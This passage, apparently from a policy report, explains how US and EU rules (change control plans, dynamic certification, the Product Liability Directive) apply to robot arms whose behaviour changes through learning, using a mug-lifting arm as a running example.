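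US medical-device law lets the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approve some changes in advance. A manufacturer can include a predetermined change control plan when it submits a device for review. The plan describes the intended changes, how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and their likely benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission. Any other significant change goes through the normal process.

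A similar plan for the mug-lifting arm might allow grip forces between 5 and 15 newtons, provided that each new version passes 300 trials and releases a dummy hand every time. An update that needed 18 newtons would require a new application. Such a plan makes the gates for updates discussed earlier legally binding. It works best for changes that engineers can describe in advance, but a robot often has to learn because something unexpected has happened. Passing all 300 trials would only bound the failure rate at about 1%, which may be too high for an arm that works beside people.

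The Machinery Regulation has a looser version of the same idea. It does not count foreseen changes as substantial modifications. For an arm with a fixed limiter, the manufacturer assesses its own planned changes, and no outside body like the FDA reviews them first. The AI Act also exempts changes from reassessment if the provider specified them at the first assessment. The Commission does not have to carry that exemption over to machinery, so manufacturers of learned limiters can't yet rely on it.

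### Authorisation that depends on current performance

Some engineers propose dynamic certification, in which a robot's permission to operate would grow or shrink depending on the evidence about it. The mug-lifting arm might start at 0.1 m/s with no one within reach. After enough successful work, it could move faster and later work beside people. After an update, a repair or a near miss, it would return to a more restricted stage until new evidence justified more freedom. Nguyen and colleagues' proposal to approve each update, instead of each model of robot, would fit this scheme well.

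A staged permit would limit the harm a bad version could do before anyone noticed. In a fleet, an update could go to five arms before it went to a hundred, so a fault could be caught while it affected only those five. But good performance at one stage is limited evidence about the next. If an arm worked alone for a month without a fault, we would still know little about how it would react to a helper's hand.

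If a robot arm is restricted after near misses, an owner responsible for reporting them has a reason not to. Recording them automatically would help. A regulator would also need enough staff and data to review permits continuously, whereas it now acts mostly on complaints, inspections and accidents.

Under the EU's Digital Omnibus, member states may let companies test high-risk AI in machinery in real conditions before sale, under a plan agreed with the authorities. A country could use such tests to find out whether permits based on performance detect dangerous updates early enough. The permission does not extend to robot arms that customers have already bought.

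### Who pays when a learned change injures someone

A manufacturer may still have to compensate an injured person after its product passes an assessment. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, holds manufacturers liable for defective products without requiring the injured person to prove negligence. It treats software as a product and requires courts to consider the effect of a product's ability to keep learning after sale when they decide whether it was defective.

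The old rules generally let a manufacturer avoid liability if the defect did not exist when it sold the product. The new directive removes this defence for defects that come from software or updates under the manufacturer's control. The manufacturer of the mug-lifting arm clearly has that control if it runs the overnight training on its own servers. Its control is less certain if the arm learns entirely on board, from the owner's data, years after the manufacturer has stopped supporting it. The directive's introduction favours the injured person in that case, since it states that a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable.

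A helper with a crushed hand would still have to show that the arm was defective and that the defect caused the injury. Courts can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and may presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. These rules help the injured person most when the weights or logs no longer exist. They also give manufacturers a reason to keep good records, because a company that cannot reconstruct its update will struggle to rebut the presumption.

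The owner may share responsibility if it trained the arm with careless demonstrations, ignored a warning or switched off the limiter. National law usually governs these claims and compensation for injured employees, so the outcome can differ between countries. The Commission proposed separate EU rules on AI liability in 2022 but withdrew the proposal in 2025. Courts will have to decide how to divide the cost when the manufacturer wrote the update procedure, the owner supplied the data and neither chose the behaviour that caused the injury.
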